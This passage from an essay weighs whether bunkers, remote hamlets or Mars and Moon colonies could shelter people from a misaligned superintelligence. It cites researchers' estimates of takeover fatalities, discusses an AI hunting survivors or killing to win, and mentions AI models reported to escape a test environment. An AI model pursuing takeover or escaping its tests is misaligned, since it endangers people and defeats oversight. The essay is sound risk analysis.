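Experts cannot estimate h as they would the yearly chance of a flood, however long they study refuges, because the danger comes from an opponent who can think. Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker acts on what the attacker knows, which may differ from what the defender knows and may include the defender's own estimates.

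In one of their invented examples, an attacker must choose between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Using a conventional assessment, the defender predicts plan B and spends the whole budget on defending against it. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. In that case, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

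The gap is small and the numbers are made up, but the best defence changed because of what the attacker could learn. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach a similar result for protecting a set of sites. They find that a planner should concentrate money where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to protect the weakest sites when the threat is an adversary. The attacker in Brown and Cox's example can make only one attack. A superintelligence in control of the world might be able to attack everywhere, which would make spreading the money less reassuring.

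An attacker can also wait. Brown and Cox describe one who strikes only when success looks likely enough, so a more patient attacker succeeds more often. An opponent might wait until a bunker's backup generator is under repair, whereas the timing of a storm doesn't depend on the state of the generator. Published advice can also help an opponent. Boyd and Wilson's rankings of island refuges are useful for planning against a pandemic because a virus can't use the information, but an opponent could use it to work out where people are likely to shelter.

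### How an opponent could find refuges

A reader of Linch's refuge proposal asked how often a bunker would need to be well hidden to be useful, for instance in a world war with automated weapons looking for targets. In a takeover by a hostile superintelligence that was looking for people, it would nearly always need to be.

The simplest way to find a bunker is through paper records. Building one takes land, diggers, concrete and usually a permit, and the firms involved keep invoices. According to Beckstead, Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC. If the company keeps a customer list, whoever obtains it has found all 1,100 at once. In the model, refuges on the same list count as little more than one, so the chance that at least one of twenty lasts five years falls from near certainty to 59%.

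Supplies also leave a trail. An AI that controlled factories and shipping could see who had bought filters, medicines and pump parts, or stop selling them. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer, emphasizes this dependence on supplies in an essay and concludes that no hiding place would work, because a superintelligence would anticipate every plan. The point about supplies is a good one, but the essay doesn't justify its certainty, because it assumes from the start that the AI could find everyone.

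A refuge with no suppliers has to run more machinery, which makes it warmer and therefore easier to find. People give off about 100 watts of heat each, so 100 people living on stored food, which eventually runs out, produce about 10 kilowatts, plus whatever their equipment adds. If they instead grow their food under lamps, they need about a megawatt of electricity, assuming the lamps and crops together turn 1% of it into food energy. Nearly all of that megawatt leaves the refuge as heat. Making food by chemical synthesis would probably take less power, but the refuge would still be warmer than one that relies on stored food.

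Radio has a similar drawback. People in a refuge can listen without revealing much, but transmitting to another refuge reveals that somebody is there. They also need to know when it is safe to come out. Unlike influenza, a superintelligence that could imitate voices and official broadcasts could falsely tell them it was safe.

An opponent can also find a refuge through the people who know about it. During the Cold War, the American government built a secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. A journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Beckstead notes that other bunkers may still be secret, so nobody can calculate a yearly rate of discovery from the known ones. But one reporter was enough to expose the Greenbrier bunker, and a superintelligence could question, bribe or deceive thousands of builders, cooks and relatives at the same time.

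Hidden nuclear weapons are the best evidence that hiding can work against a determined opponent. States protect them by burying them, moving them and building many of them, and refuges have roughly the same options. For decades, these methods made it impossible to destroy a country's whole arsenal in a first strike. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that advances in technology are now undermining these protections. If human governments are getting better at finding things that rival militaries spend billions on hiding, a private bunker would be hard to hide from a superintelligence.

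Moving would help people hide, as it does for missile submarines. *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader* analyses a game in which an evader hides in one of several boxes and can move between them during the search. The searcher cannot see what the evader does, but the evader can watch the searcher and exploit mistakes. In a takeover, the searcher would probably have these advantages instead. People in a sealed bunker would know almost nothing about the search, and the bunker couldn't move. A submarine could keep moving, but its crew would need a port after a few months.

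### How a search could end

All this assumes that the opponent keeps searching, but it might stop for several reasons. Little has been written about most of them, so what follows is mainly reasoning.

The AI might break down because of a software fault that appears only after it has changed itself many times, or it might finish its goal, if that goal can be finished. Survivors could not count on either, and would have trouble confirming from underground that either had happened.

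The AI might also destroy the industry it runs on. Computer chips wear out, and making new ones takes electricity, very pure materials and machines that need spare parts from all over the world. An AI that killed most people before it had robots to replace them might search for survivors for a few years and then slowly fail. This is probably the best hope for people with a few years of food. But a competent planner would foresee this and wait until it no longer needed human workers, like Brown and Cox's patient attacker. The hope therefore applies mainly if the AI is reckless, or has to act early because people are about to shut it down.

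Other AIs might fight a misaligned superintelligence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers whether friendly systems could protect people from hostile ones and finds the outcome uncertain. Defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore, and a hostile AI that won in one crucial area could bring down the rest of the defence. A war between AIs might draw effort away from the search for people in hiding. But it might also make the surface uninhabitable, and the winner might be no friendlier than the loser.

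People outside the refuge could also defeat the superintelligence. The refuge would then have kept its occupants alive until others rescued them, which would be valuable to the occupants but would have done little for the species.

Finally, the AI might be much less capable than a superintelligence. If it had only a 1% chance per year of finding each of 20 refuges, at least one would almost certainly last a century. Refuges look far better in this case, but an AI this limited might also fail to take control in the first place, and the disaster would then be a lesser one that people could recover from.

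The model can include these possibilities as a yearly chance that the search ends. If that chance is 5%, the search lasts 20 years on average, and with h back at 10%, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 refuges is still undiscovered when it ends. If the yearly chance of ending is 1%, the search lasts a century on average and the chance that a refuge remains undiscovered falls below 30%. Both results assume that refuges never run out of food or spare parts, but a bunker with three years of supplies would run out before a search that ended in year four.

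### Would a hamlet outlast a bunker?

Some people who discuss survival online conclude that the best refuge from an AI would be a few huts in a remote forest, with no electricity and nothing worth mining underneath. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* similarly recommends living on a boat or in a place without valuable ores. It also recommends being as harmless as possible, on the theory that only another artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can, could threaten an advanced one.

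A hamlet does have one large advantage over a shelter, because it can keep growing food. Beckstead found that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food, but a farming village could still be there at the end of a 20-year search. It also leaves no record of filter purchases or construction contracts. There are also many villages. If 200 of them each faced a 10% yearly risk of discovery, at least one would have a 64% chance of surviving 50 years.

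Fields or clearings and smoke from cooking fires make even a remote hamlet visible. Even the "largely uncontacted" peoples are on a list kept by Survival International, which campaigns for their rights, and most have met outsiders at least once. Remote villages are safe now mainly because few people want anything they have. This would protect them from an AI only if it had no use for their land and was indifferent to whether they lived, so the case for hamlets depends more on the AI's goals than on its ability to search.

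Hamlets are also more exposed to changes in the outside world. A bunker's occupants could wait out a few months of fallout or a passing epidemic that would kill villagers in the open. If crops failed everywhere for two years, all the villages would starve, however many there were, but people in a bunker with three years of food would not. In the model, equipped bunkers probably have a higher h and hamlets a higher c. A hamlet is the better choice if the danger lasts for decades and doesn't target small farmers, and a bunker is better if the danger is severe but short. A software engineer who moved to the forest with solar panels, a satellite phone and a crate of antibiotics would leave the kind of records a bunker's owner does, but without the bunker's physical protection.

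## Whether an AI in control would leave survivors alive

A superintelligence that had already won would need some reason to deliberately kill a few hundred people in a bunker or a forest. It might want to stop them from building something that could threaten it, or it might have started killing people in order to win and then carried on. It could also kill them without considering them, if its factories made the Earth unfit to live on.

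### Survivors as a threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, explains why an AI might kill everyone. People who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be able to challenge the first even if they could not. They could also try sabotage. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to catch every hidden project.

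In the comments under Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter added that several AI guards for every living person would need few resources compared with the energy that keeps the person alive.

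That seems right for an AI with complete control, but it makes hiding more dangerous, because guards can only watch people they have found. Two hundred people behind a blast door with generators and a rack of servers are harder to supervise than a man living openly in Ohio without a computer, and an AI worried about rivals would have more reason to dig them out. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* advises being harmless, but one reader objected that people kill a lot of ants, so harmlessness might not save them either.

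### Killing in order to win

An AI that has not yet won has stronger reasons to kill. Christiano worries most here about weaker systems, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to make sure people are harmless without killing them. Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), and adds that failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many people.

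A reader of the *Notes* suggested that an AI with enough working robots and factories might start a nuclear war because it would hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also takes some comfort from the fact that human coups usually kill few people. Other readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign buyers for their oil, while an AI with robots would need neither. This is a good objection, but it applies only once robots can replace human workers.

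Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' delay would hardly matter to an AI that owns everything, but it could decide a war, so neither side could risk slowing down to spare the people caught between them.

These dangers should shrink once one side has won. People who could stay out of the way until then might benefit a good deal, provided the winner's industry left them somewhere to live.

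### Death as a by-product

A superintelligence gathering resources would probably build factories and use their output to build more factories. The heat from this industry would eventually make the Earth too hot for people, and an AI indifferent to them would have no reason to stop there. Greenblatt gives boiling the oceans and taking the planet apart for materials as examples of what such an expansion might do.

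By a rough calculation, the heat could become deadly within about 13 years if an AI's industry started from today's energy use and doubled it every year, drawing on nuclear fusion or power beamed from space. (Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, because they mostly use energy the Earth was absorbing anyway.) People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After about 13 doublings, the industry's waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the planet would be roughly 50°C hotter. If each doubling took a month, this would take about 13 months.

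A bunker would stay cool for a while, because rock thirty metres down would take nearly 30 years to warm by half as much as the surface. A family with three years of food would therefore run out while the bunker was still cool, and nobody could farm on the surface. A refuge that made its own food would last longer, but the groundwater or ice that cooled it would be warming up or gone.

Nobody has looked for this family, so their yearly chance of discovery in the search model is zero. But a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes every shelter fail, is close to certain, and neither better hiding nor more bunkers would help.

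In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the common argument that the solar system is large enough for a superintelligence to take what it needs elsewhere and leave the Earth alone. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that catches all its light. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI's ability to spare the sunlight doesn't mean it will, just as Arnault's ability to afford $77 doesn't mean he will give it to a stranger.

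People probably could not buy the sunlight with their work. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse, but Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries go on existing. After cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to glue factories. Likewise, an AI would leave people their light in exchange for work only if it could not use the light to make something more valuable itself, and it probably could.

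The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight and not just a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems because those sell. An ambitious system would have a lot to gain from the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* notes that it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and mass sets a physical limit on how much a computer can calculate.

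The Earth might not freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun, although Soares expects it to. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would have to give off most of the captured energy as infrared heat, and some of that would reach the Earth. But crops cannot grow on infrared light, and people in a bunker might not discover the problem until they came up to plant.

Yudkowsky's reasoning seems sound, but he says it rebuts only the claim that an AI with no interest in people would spare them because space is big. It doesn't cover an AI with even a faint interest in them.

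### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would hinder the AI mainly by delaying its expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. An AI that wants to use the whole universe would lose resources during a delay, because the universe is expanding and carrying some galaxies permanently out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that this loss is probably well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use.

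Christiano's range is a billionth to a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), the Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin reached a similarly tiny figure by a different method. He allows ten tonnes of space station per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone, which is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system. Ten tonnes may be too low, since by his own figures the International Space Station needs 50 tonnes per person. At 50 tonnes, the share would still be less than one part in ten billion.

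An AI could spare people without sparing the Earth. In the discussion under the *Notes*, Greenblatt suggested that an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters for everyone, move people into them, and then finish expanding. In that case, a private bunker could at most keep its owner alive until the AI moved them into one of its own shelters.

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources. He calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion human bodies running, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But he argues that this would not give the AI a reason to spare people. He makes the comparison with Bernard Arnault giving $77 to random causes until his money ran out. Arnault would fund fewer than three billion of them, and any particular cause would probably miss out because there are so many possible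 ones. The two sides agree that keeping people alive would take few resources, but disagree about whether the AI would want them alive at all.

### Whether a little caring would be enough

An AI might care slightly about humans because they take up so much of its training material, or because they made it. Christiano finds it plausible that an AI could come to care in many such ways. He could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care a bit, but not 10%. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny amount, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

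Even an AI that cares slightly about humans might not spare them. One reader of the *Notes* compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. If they take up the same room in her basket, she buys only peaches rather than filling 1% of it with apples. Likewise, an AI might mildly prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still give it up for one more galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he means caring enough to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that billionth is. He says most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, so minds of this kind exist. He is right, but humans are the only known example.

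Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could care about people in many ways that people would hate. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to end. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. It might keep humans but edit them to suit its taste, much as a kind person might edit the cruelty out of parasites. These examples show persuasively how badly mercy could turn out, but people are still alive in several of them. They are therefore a stronger argument that humans would lose control of their future than that no group of humans would outlive the takeover.

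The AI might also keep people because other minds would give it something in return. It could expect to meet aliens one day who would trade for a living human civilisation. It could also try to bargain with minds it will never meet by working out what they would want and trusting them to do the same, which philosophers call acausal trade. Greenblatt thinks trade is more likely than kindness to save people. Soares is sceptical, and expects that most versions would involve something people would call death, such as an AI that scans everyone's brain, destroys the bodies and sells the copies a billion years later. A buyer might even prefer a frozen copy to a living community that has changed over the years, so trade might not keep people in a bunker alive.

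### A letter to the machine

Turchin hopes to give the AI further reasons to leave survivors alive. He published his message openly so that any future AI would read it. He addresses it mainly to "young" AIs, which are smarter than people but not yet secure. He considers these the most dangerous kind because they have competitors and could still lose.

Much of the letter depends on the idea that others may judge the AI. Turchin argues that the AI cannot be sure its world is real, so it may be inside a test that humans or a more powerful AI have built to see how it treats the weak. Aliens might also judge it by how it treated its makers. If either possibility has even a small chance of being true, it would be worth spending a millionth of its resources on people as a precaution. He also thinks that people could be useful, as workers or as subjects for studying how civilisations develop, which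 would help the AI predict what sort of aliens it might meet. Waiting would also let the AI change its mind later, since killing everyone is hard to undo. *Epistle to the Successor*, a similar message, adds that people whom an AI had killed and brought back would be much less inclined to trust it.

Each of these reasons has a weakness. An AI might suspect that it is in a test that rewards ruthlessness, or in one that has nothing to do with humans. Turchin answers that killing people is still the riskier choice, because letting them live leaves every option open. Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University quoted in proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), draws the opposite lesson from the simulation argument. He says that if people are only code, an AI has no compelling reason not to delete them. An AI that could build better workers would not need human ones,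 and it could learn a lot about civilisations from only a few thousand people. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a hostile reply to another plea of this kind, accepts that some of the arguments justify keeping some humans, but nowhere near the present number.

The letter also contains claims that would make a careful reader suspicious. Turchin writes that he may be a messenger from the owners of the simulation and can offer an AI infinite rewards, and says he does this to stop others from making such claims first. He estimates about a 1% chance that a message like his would make a dangerous AI safer. A superintelligence could think of the letter's better arguments without his help, but he may be right that timing matters, since a young AI could act before it had thought of them.

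### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimated how likely these possibilities are in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". In every estimate, he assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industry as a by-product | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
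| An AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

The first row comes from a chain of guesses. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gave about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient, was racing a rival, or never acted on the motive. Together, these give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. Stronger motives or slower industry improve the odds a little.

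Later, in the discussion under the *Notes*, he raised the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He gave only about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons, and relied more on trade. Small changes in beliefs about alien buyers, on whom nobody has any data, can therefore change the total a lot.

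In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity and leave the rest alive. He thinks people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to kill everyone who was left. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. If AIs did take over, he would expect about 89% of people to die on average. Refuges help most when some people die and others live, so they would help less if Levin is right than if Greenblatt is.

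### When a refuge would decide the outcome

If the AI will spare people, a refuge matters mainly during the fighting, when germs, bombs or hunger could otherwise kill those inside. If it won't, a refuge keeps them alive only until the food runs out or the heat gets in.

Greenblatt's original figures give a rough upper limit on how much a refuge could help one person in a takeover. If it protected its owner perfectly during the fighting, except when the fighting killed everyone, and did nothing for him afterwards, his chance of dying would fall from about 50% to about 35%. That would be well worth having, but a real shelter would do much less, because the owner would have to be inside at the right moment with the right supplies, and the AI might investigate what he was hiding.

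Cases in which a refuge saves the species are harder to find. The takeover would have to kill everyone outside, and Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from the takeover itself at only about 5%. The people inside would have to survive whatever killed the others, which depends on whether an AI can reach the last isolated groups. The AI would then need a reason to let them live, but an AI with such a reason would probably have kept some people alive even without a refuge.

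The exception is an AI that changes its mind. A young AI might kill nearly everyone because it was afraid of losing, and only later, when it was secure, consider that aliens might trade for living humans or begin to regret what it had done. If a few hundred people were still alive underground by then, their refuge would have prevented extinction. This is possible, but the AI would have to change its mind before its industry ruined the planet or the survivors ran out of food. Even then, they might not be the only humans it could save. Turchin asks any AI that feels it must kill humanity to freeze or scan people's brains first, and an AI that did so could bring people back even if no one had survived.

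## How much protection the distance to Mars would give

In 2012 Elon Musk showed Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, around his rocket company SpaceX. Musk said a colony on Mars would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there. The technology site Gizmodo, retelling a New York Times account, reports that Musk was speechless and soon invested in DeepMind.

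In July 2026, answering a critic who had made a similar objection, Musk wrote that he had always known dangers from Earth would threaten Mars too. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a post on the site of a company that sells Tesla accessories, sets out his defence that the trip is hard. It takes about six months, and ships can leave only about once every 26 months, so a disaster on Earth might end before it reached Mars. Musk claims only that Mars improves the odds of survival.

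Relying on distance makes sense for a hazard that has no intentions, but how much it protects against an opponent depends on what the opponent has to send to Mars. A spacecraft takes months to get there, while a radio signal takes minutes.

### Germs and signals

The travel time would stop most germs. Even a disease that took two weeks to cause symptoms would do so within the first tenth of a 180-day flight to Mars. The settlers could then refuse to let the ship land, though its passengers would have nowhere else to go. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, names pandemics as a danger that a colony would guard against by being far away. This is true of most pandemics, but an infection like HIV, which can go unnoticed for years, could still get through, and a superintelligence designing a germ for Mars could give it a similar delay.

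Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres given in SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond*, a signal takes 12.5 minutes each way. This delay makes live control from Earth nearly impossible. For example, an AI on Earth could not fly a drone through a Martian corridor. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, says that a distant operator can smoothly correct a robot's movements only if their cycle lasts at least eight times the round-trip delay, which is more than three hours for Mars at its average distance.

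A misaligned superintelligence would not need to control an attack on Mars from Earth, because it could send a program that makes its own decisions after it arrives. Over a link carrying 100 megabits a second, ten megabytes of malicious code would take less than a second to transmit, plus the signal's travel time to Mars. A complete one-terabyte AI system would take about 22 hours.

The signal delay between Earth and Mars would not give people on Earth extra time to warn the settlers, because a transmitted attack and a radio warning both travel at the speed of light. Suppose an AI transmits its attack at noon, and an engineer notices and radios a warning at 12:05. With Mars at its average distance, the attack arrives at about 12:12 and the warning at about 12:17. The warning would be five minutes late at any distance. It could arrive first only if someone sent it before the attack, which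 might happen if the AI spent days fighting for control of the Earth before it turned to Mars. But a careful AI could have put its software on Mars months earlier, set to stay inactive until the attack.

The settlers could protect themselves by holding all new software for two months before installing it, while listening for trouble on Earth. This would catch an attack that became apparent on Earth within those two months, but it would miss code that stayed dormant for three. It would also delay urgent repairs. A power company in Ohio could adopt the same rule, so this protection would not depend on the distance to Mars.

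### What a long warning is worth

Physical attacks would be much slower. Turyshev calculates that the trip to Mars takes 259 days on the lowest-energy route, and uses 180 days for a faster one. If an AI took over Earth at a random moment, waited for the next good launch date and used the faster route, the settlers would have 19 months on average before anything reached them, which is longer than anyone in a bunker on Earth could expect.

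A spacecraft could be used as a weapon against a Mars colony by not braking when it arrives. By Turyshev's figures, a craft reaching Mars on the slow route carries 15.7 megajoules per kilogram, nearly four times the energy of the same mass of TNT. A 20-tonne craft would carry as much energy as about 75 tonnes of TNT, although the thin atmosphere would absorb some of it. An AI with better engines would not have to wait for a launch window. A craft averaging 50 kilometres a second would cover the average distance between Earth and Mars in 52 days, and each kilogram would hit with 300 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT.

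Settlers would be easy to kill this way. People in a bunker with a cracked wall can usually still breathe, but people in a Martian habitat that loses pressure have only minutes to react. To use a 19-month warning, settlers would need telescopes to find small dark objects, weapons to deflect them and spare habitats far enough apart that one hit would not destroy them all. During those 19 months, the attacker's industry would triple if it doubled every year, or grow about 500,000-fold if it doubled every month. By comparison, the settlement of 1,000 people in Turyshev's main example grows by 1% a year.

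The settlers would also have been receiving ships from Earth all along. In one of Turyshev's cases, 100 cargo deliveries arrive at each opportunity, and an AI that controlled the factories and launch sites could tamper with any of them. A young Mars colony could not turn ships away for a while, as a quarantined island could, because it would need the supplies.

### Living without Earth

Suppose the AI ignored Mars completely. The shipments would still stop, and the settlers would survive only if they were self-sufficient.

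Estimates of how many people a self-sufficient colony would need vary enormously. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 settlers might have enough working hours between them to make what they needed to survive. Musk has usually put the number at a million. Salotti was looking for a bare minimum, while Musk wants a city with its own industry, and it is hard to see how 110 people could make computer chips and antibiotics as well as grow their food.

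Turyshev starts instead from the equipment. He allows 30 tonnes per person, so 1,000 people need 30,000 tonnes, plus 572 tonnes of starting food and air. Bringing everything from Earth in 20-tonne loads would take 1,529 successful landings. At 100 landings per launch opportunity, the first and last would be more than 32 years apart. With 100-tonne loads, 306 landings would be enough, and at the same rate they would take about six and a half years. No one has yet landed much more than a tonne on Mars in a single landing.

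Making nine-tenths of the equipment on Mars would cut the number of 20-tonne landings to 179, but the settlers would have to produce 27,000 tonnes of working hardware, as well as the machines to make it. Equipment also wears out, at about 5% a year in this example. A settlement that began with 3,000 tonnes and made another 1,000 tonnes a year would never reach 30,000 tonnes. It would level off at about 19,900 tonnes, when all its output would go to replacing worn-out equipment. If it made 3,000 tonnes a year, it would reach 30,000 tonnes in about 13 years.

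How much a colony makes by weight is also a poor guide to its independence. In a smaller example, Turyshev imagines a plant on Mars that makes 100 tonnes of products a year. It cuts imports for those products by 84%, but still needs 16 tonnes of ingredients and parts from Earth each year. A colony could make all its own walls and shielding and still die for lack of a few kilograms of sensors. Stocks would postpone this, as Henry's food does for him. Turyshev's starting stock of food lasts two years, so settlers who had not yet learned to grow their own would run out a year before Henry.

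The air could also fail. In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare complex of greenhouses in Arizona, to live for two years on what grew inside. Over 16 months the oxygen in their air fell from 20.9% to about 14.5%, roughly equivalent to breathing at 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues later found that microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. The bare concrete, which the designers had not expected to matter, was absorbing much of that carbon dioxide before plants could turn it back into oxygen.

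A Mars base would probably rely on machines with measured flows of gas rather than a copy of a rainforest, so its designers might avoid this mistake, but they would probably make others. A delivery of oxygen fixed the problem in Arizona, but after a takeover there would be no one to send oxygen to Mars.

People would have to raise children there too. Nobody knows whether humans can carry a pregnancy to term or grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. In one experiment with mice, the lowest gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle was 67% of Earth's. Turyshev does not treat that as a threshold for humans, but he concludes that no one can yet say when there will be an independent population beyond Earth.

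### Depending on robots

The distance creates another weakness, because Earth cannot supervise fast or delicate work on Mars. If 100 robots each needed half an hour of human help a day, the settlers would spend 50 hours a day helping them. They would want robots that could make more decisions themselves, which would require running capable AI inside the settlement.

Those robots would probably share software. Turyshev calculates the effect of cutting repair time from 48 hours to 6 for two robots that back each other up. If they fail independently, both are out of action together one-eighth as often. Adding a small chance of a shared failure reduces the improvement from a factor of 8 to a factor of 1.36. This is the common-cause problem again, and a hostile AI would look for such a shared fault. Losing every computer would also be more dangerous on Mars than in a forest hamlet, which could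 carry on farming, because computers would run the colony's air supply.

### An archive nobody could fetch

In an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk proposed keeping copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. According to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, the dangers he named were a natural disaster, a world war, and a superintelligence that destroys all or almost all people. He feared another dark age like the one in which Europeans forgot how to build what the Romans had built. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) describes laser-engraved text on stone, which would last for millennia without electricity. The project has no budget or launch date.

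An archive of knowledge kept off Earth could help settlers who already lived near it. Survivors on Earth who no longer knew how to make engines couldn't build the rocket they would need to reach it, so a copy stored in a dry cave on Earth would be more useful to them. After a takeover by a superintelligence, survivors would not be free to use much of what they already knew.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that Musk also suggested in the interview that people could act as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile. An AI that agreed would have a reason to keep some humans alive, and perhaps to keep them away from its own hardware. But it could choose where to put them, and their survival would depend on its decision rather than on the distance.

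### Which comes first

A colony can help only if it can already survive without Earth when the disaster happens. In February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes his estimate that the Moon city could take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars.

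| | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, one way | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Flight | about 2 days | about 6 months |
| Launch opportunities | every 10 days | every 26 months |
| Musk's estimate for a city | under 10 years | over 20 years |

The Moon is quicker to settle than Mars because it is closer, but it would also be quicker to attack. If Musk is right that distance protects people, a settlement on the Moon, where his company is now building first, would be less protected than one on Mars.

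Musk's dates for reaching Mars have usually been too early. Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* reports that in 2016 he proposed landing an uncrewed capsule there by 2018, and a year later suggested that Starship, his largest rocket, could land there in 2022. Neither happened, and SpaceX will also miss the launch opportunity in late 2026. Starship is making progress, though. VietNamNet's *SpaceX sẽ làm gì tiếp theo sau kỳ tích Starship vừa lập?* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 SpaceX recovered the rocket's upper stage from orbit for the first time, catching it with mechanical arms after a flight of more than 22 hours. The company still has to prove that it can keep a crew alive for months and land them safely on Mars, and it has no firm schedule for sending people. Turyshev calls a first expedition within 10 to 20 years an optimistic possibility, and expects a maintained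 settlement with its own industry to come decades later.

A settlement of 1,000 people growing by 10% a year would then need more than 72 years to reach Musk's figure of one million.

AI is advancing faster than plans to settle Mars. The views on extinction that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports come from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. On average, those researchers also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which is roughly when Musk hopes for a city on Mars. Musk seems to expect advanced AI far sooner. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* reports that he posted "We are in the Singularity" after two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026 and got into another company's systems. He meant the point at which AI begins to outrun human control or understanding. If both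 of his timelines are right, the Mars city will arrive after the danger it is supposed to guard against.

AI might speed up the work in space, but people would then need very capable AI before the colony existed, so they would face much of the risk without its protection.

Turyshev shows how much a colony's protection depends on whether it is ready before the disaster. He assumes a 1% chance that humanity on Earth dies out within a century, with the risk spread evenly, and a colony that offers no protection for the first 30 years but afterwards has a 90% chance of surviving such a disaster. The colony lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.37%. If four-fifths of the risk falls in the first 30 years, which seems more realistic for AI, the chance falls only to 0.82%. Even that reduction assumes the colony has a 90% chance of survival, which is far too high if whatever killed everyone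 on Earth is also trying to reach Mars.

### When Mars might help

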